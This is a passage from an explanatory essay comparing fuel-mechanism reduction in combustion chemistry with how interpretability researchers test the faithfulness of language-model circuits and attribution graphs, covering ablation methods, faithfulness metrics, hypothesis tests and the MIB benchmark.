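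Changing the fuel mixture caused more problems. At 800 and 900 K, the 386-species mechanism's error stayed near 10% for most mixtures but became unacceptably large when the fuel was mostly iso-octane. The 276-species mechanism worked well only near the original mixture. At 1,200 K, the high-temperature mechanisms remained acceptable even for pure iso-octane, because different fuels share more of their important reactions at high temperatures. Including the three pure fuels in the reduction from the start solved the problem, but the resulting mechanism had 576 species.

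Some chemists reduce each pure fuel separately and then combine the results. When Niemeyer and Sung tried this with a 30% error limit for each fuel, the combined mechanism had 355 species and a largest error of 100.7%. Reducing the mixture as a whole gave a smaller mechanism, with 301 species and a largest error of 28.9%. The combined mechanism lacked eight reactions in which toluene exchanges a hydrogen atom with one of the other fuels, and restoring them lowered the largest error to 30.5%. An interpretability researcher who combined circuits from two prompts on different topics could make the same mistake, since neither circuit would include a step that occurs only when both topics appear together.

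The reactor simulations also exposed a fault in the detailed mechanism. With exactly enough oxygen to burn the fuel, it predicted temperatures above the equilibrium limit, because material was accumulating in a species that almost no reactions consumed. Niemeyer and Sung deleted that species before continuing. A skeletal mechanism can therefore closely match the detailed one and still mispredict how the fuel burns.

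Stagni, Frassoldati and colleagues argue in *Skeletal mechanism reduction through species-targeted sensitivity analysis* that ignition delay is too narrow a target because it leaves flame speed and pollutants uncontrolled. Some pollutants take orders of magnitude longer to form than the fuel takes to ignite. Their method removes each uncertain species in turn and measures how much the whole concentration curve of a target species changes. They used it to build two methane mechanisms that satisfactorily reproduced nitric oxide formation.

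Testing can also show where a reduction has to stop. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Development of efficient and accurate skeletal mechanisms for hydrocarbon fuels*, cut a 71-species model of ethylene combustion to 25 species and then to 24. Both versions predicted ignition delay and flame speed accurately, but a 19-species version, only five species smaller, no longer represented the reaction processes correctly. Accuracy at one size is therefore a poor guide to whether a few more removals are safe.

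### Preserving a function instead of a curve

Biologists sometimes care more about what a network does for the cell than about exact concentrations. Proulx-Giraldeau, Rademaker and François (2017), in *Untangling the hairball*, reduce models while preserving a "fitness", a number that measures how well the network performs a chosen function.

One function is adaptation, in which an output responds to a change in its input and then returns to its old level. For this they maximise

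fitness = largest deviation + ε / final deviation

where ε sets how much the return to the old level counts. A network scores well if its output moves a long way and then comes back.

Their algorithm multiplies and divides the model's parameters by 10, one at a time and in pairs, and recalculates the fitness each time. Among the changes that leave the fitness the same or slightly better, it picks one that alters the fitness least and takes those parameters to zero or infinity, which removes them from the model. It then repeats the process.

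They also applied the algorithm to immune recognition. A T cell has to respond to even a few molecules that bind to it for slightly longer than a critical time, but not to many molecules that bind for slightly less. Fitness here is the mutual information between the output and the binding time, or how much the output reveals about the binding time when the number of molecules varies. The algorithm reduced a model with nearly a hundred transition rates to one with two parameters.

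If a two-parameter model still tells the molecules apart, the function doesn't need the other parameters, but the original model may have worked differently. The adaptation networks started with arbitrary parameters and did not adapt at first, so the algorithm searched for a simple network that performs the function, not one that copies the original's behaviour. When the algorithm gets stuck, it can also let rates that were equal in the original model vary separately, so the reduced network may use a mechanism that the original did not allow.

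### Testing an attribution graph by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by changing features inside the language model. In one test, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it. The graphs could have failed this test, for instance if inactive parts of the model had become active and compensated for the missing feature.

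The test would have missed other mistakes. The comparison ignores signs, so a graph could show one feature activating another when it actually suppresses it, and still pass. Rank correlation ignores the size of effects, so predictions that were all ten times too large would score the same. And because the experiments hold attention fixed, they cannot detect a missing effect on attention.

To test particular claims, Ameisen and colleagues steer whole supernodes, usually by reversing the sign of their features' activations. This is a stronger intervention than ablation, but it is sometimes still too weak. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", reversing the features for "say _A" hardly affected the output, but multiplying their activations by −5 changed it. They call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. One reason they give for needing such large changes is that the experiments capture the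 mechanisms only partly.

They also have to choose where the intervention ends. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so they calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and let the later layers respond. They typically try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a wrong claim. Suppose an edge is wrong but each of ten ranges has a 10% chance of producing a convincing effect anyway. If those chances were independent, at least one range would look convincing 65% of the time. Results from neighbouring ranges are probably similar, so the real increase would be smaller.

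Claims about direct effects are even harder to refute. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C making a word more likely. With attention fixed, the experiment uses the same linear weights between A and B as the graph does. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and the result is guaranteed if the intervention ends at B's layer. A fall in B after suppressing A is therefore almost no evidence for the graph, but a fall in C is evidence because the change has to pass through the model's own later computation.

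The best evidence comes from checking for effects that should be absent according to the graph. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", suppressing the features for one number's last digit suppressed the whole path for the last digit, but left the path for the sum's approximate size mostly intact. Strong steering and a favourable range make it easier to find an effect, but not to keep the other path unchanged.

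A graph can also predict where an intervention should work. In the acronym graph, "Analytics" features act mainly through other features in layer 13 and later. Suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore have less effect if the intervention extends past layer 13, because it holds fixed layers that would otherwise respond. A graph that put those later features in the wrong layers would fail this test.

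### How the removal method changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers remove everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed, for example, in whether they replaced whole components or single edges, which values they substituted, and at which token positions.

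Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit, which originally scored 87%. Wang and colleagues got that score by replacing whole attention heads with average activations, except at the positions where the circuit uses them. Replacing single edges corresponds best to the circuit they described, but it raised the median score well above 100%. Scores were generally lower when the replacement values came from another sentence instead of an average, and when activations were replaced at every position. Some procedures gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

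A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after calculating a percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two hypothetical prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, for a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

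Scores also varied widely across individual prompts. In some cases, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case too.

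None of this shows which procedure is right, so researchers also tested tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". An edge in this network carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge looks unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but it looks essential when the value is replaced with zero, because that destroys the position information.

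Earlier researchers had counted this edge as part of the true circuit, but the search algorithms they tested replaced values with those from other inputs, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of replacement to define the true circuit, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

The removal method therefore partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros for the name-completion circuit if it should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and averages if it should only explain which name comes next. Chemists don't face this choice when they drop a species, because zero concentration is a real physical state in which that species' reactions stop.

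### Testing circuits against random ones

Faithfulness scores also need something to compare them with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests for any circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model each outscore the other on about half of the examples, give or take 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
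- **Minimality:** removing any edge has a larger effect than removing most edges that someone added to the circuit at random.

The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The four trained circuits perform induction, complete names, predict the next variable name in Python documentation (docstring), and complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a year after 1973 (greater-than).

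| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be accurate, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below the model would fail, while one that scored 10 higher than the model on half the examples and 10 lower on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a clear violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass.

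The failures of minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit and about 20% from the name-completion circuit with little change in faithfulness.

The trained circuits still did much better than chance. The circuits for name completion and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of edges from the rest of the model.

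Shi and colleagues removed circuits for the name completion and greater-than tasks by replacing their values with values from an altered sentence. This did more damage than removing the entire model the same way. The anomaly disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough by itself to judge a circuit.

### When one task is really several

A circuit's score also depends on which examples count as the same task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2B by how much the model's performance depended on them, then compared the rankings across subtasks.

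All the subtasks relied on some of the same components, but the rankings fell into roughly five groups. Adding a long number to a short one was in a different group from adding a short number to a long one, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

A circuit found on one of these groups may therefore be wrong for another, as the 276-species fuel model was wrong for other mixtures. A chemist already knows that temperature and composition matter, but someone studying addition might not think to test the two orders separately.

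### Scoring circuits of many sizes

Most faithfulness scores measure one circuit, whose size depends on a threshold. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) to compare circuit-finding methods without relying on a single threshold. Each method ranks the model's edges, and the benchmark tests circuits of several sizes built from that ranking.

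For a circuit C, the full model M and an empty circuit ∅, the faithfulness score is

f(C) = [Q(C) − Q(∅)] / [Q(M) − Q(∅)]

where Q is performance on the task. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than an empty one, and 1 means that it matches the model. If C_k contains a share k of the edges, the benchmark calculates two numbers:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, for k from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

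The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average score over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap from a perfect match, and 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both from a few sizes.

In the earlier example graph, features A, B, C and D contribute +5, −5, +4 and +4 to an output of 8. Suppose one method adds the features in order of absolute size, and another adds the positive ones first.

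| Order | Output after each feature | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5, 0, 4, 8 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| A, C, D, B | 5, 9, 13, 8 | 1.09 | 0.28 |

The circuit with only A and B scores 0 on the benchmark, which reveals the cancellation that unsigned influence scores don't show. But the second order scores better on both measures, even though it puts B, the only feature that opposes the answer, last.

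*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for a related reason: a method that correctly finds important negative components will add them early, which lowers f and makes its CMD worse. This is a fair objection to using CMD to judge whether a method has found the important parts, but a low f is still a warning for anyone who wants to use one of the small circuits by itself.

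A circuit can also have a high CPR without being faithful to the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, suggests using CPR to find circuits that perform a task well and CMD to explain the model's full algorithm. On name completion in Gemma-2, one method's average CPR was 5.6, so its circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model did. Like the fitness-based reductions, these circuits performed the function without copying the original.

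That figure comes from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, who entered the competition with better ways of selecting edges once another method has scored them. They first checked whether the scores were stable by recalculating them on ten random samples of the data. For name completion in GPT-2, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others, as did 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. These edges seemed to help or hinder the right answer depending on which examples were sampled.

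Leaving out the unstable edges did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In validation tests on name completion, leaving them out improved CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 for Gemma-2 but worsened CMD from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5. An edge with an inconsistent sign may still matter on many individual prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual greedy selection with an algorithm that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In early experiments, it found circuits with much higher totals that were not much more faithful. With their final combination of methods, CMD improved for four of the six pairs of model and task, by less than 5% each time, and got worse for the other two. They suspect that the scores are inaccurate. Another possible reason is that adding up separate edge scores ignores how the edges interact. In either case, a higher total doesn't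 show that a circuit is more faithful, so the circuit still has to be run to test it.

The benchmark does not test attribution graphs directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses it to evaluate an attribution method on Llama 3.1, notes that the benchmark's circuits consist of attention heads and MLPs, which are much larger units than individual neurons or features. CMD is also an average over circuit sizes, so a good value doesn't guarantee that any particular circuit is accurate enough to use.

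### How the two practices compare

The main differences are these:

| | Combustion chemistry | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Ignition delay, often with flame speed or reactor temperature as a further check | Usually a logit difference, or the direction of an intervention's effect |
| Domain | Stated ranges of temperature, pressure and mixture | One prompt, or a set of similar prompts |
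| Error limit | Largest relative error, set before the reduction | Usually none, with an average score reported afterwards |
| Meaning of removal | The species and its reactions are absent | A zero, an average or a value from another input |
| Tests in new settings | Other devices and fuel mixtures | Sometimes new examples of the same task |
| Changes to internal parts | Absent from the toluene study | Common |

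Chemists are stricter on most of these points, but not on the last. Niemeyer and Sung compared temperatures, flame speeds and concentrations, but they did not change the same reaction rate in both mechanisms to see whether the two responded alike. Their reduced mechanism might therefore match the detailed one for the wrong reasons. Interpretability researchers want to know how the model works, so they need intervention tests more and have more reason to make them hard to pass.

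Looser tests have a reasonable defence. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs mainly to generate hypotheses about specific mechanisms, which they then test in the model. A graph can be useful for this even if most of it is wrong, as long as the researcher tests the part that matters. They also argue that a mechanism can be worth finding even if the output doesn't depend on it, since several mechanisms often contribute to the same answer in parallel. A strict test of necessity would reject each of these mechanisms.

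The domain is also harder to define for a language model than for an engine. An engine designer can describe the relevant conditions with a few numbers and run simulations across the whole range. Nobody can list all the prompts a language model might receive, and there is no obvious scale for spacing them out.

This defence works for a graph presented as a source of ideas. It doesn't justify claiming that the graph contains everything important, or choosing the strength and layer of an intervention after seeing which ones work. Some domains are also small enough to list in full, such as the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A researcher could use some of those sums to choose the strength and layers, fix an error limit, and then test the graph's predictions on the rest.
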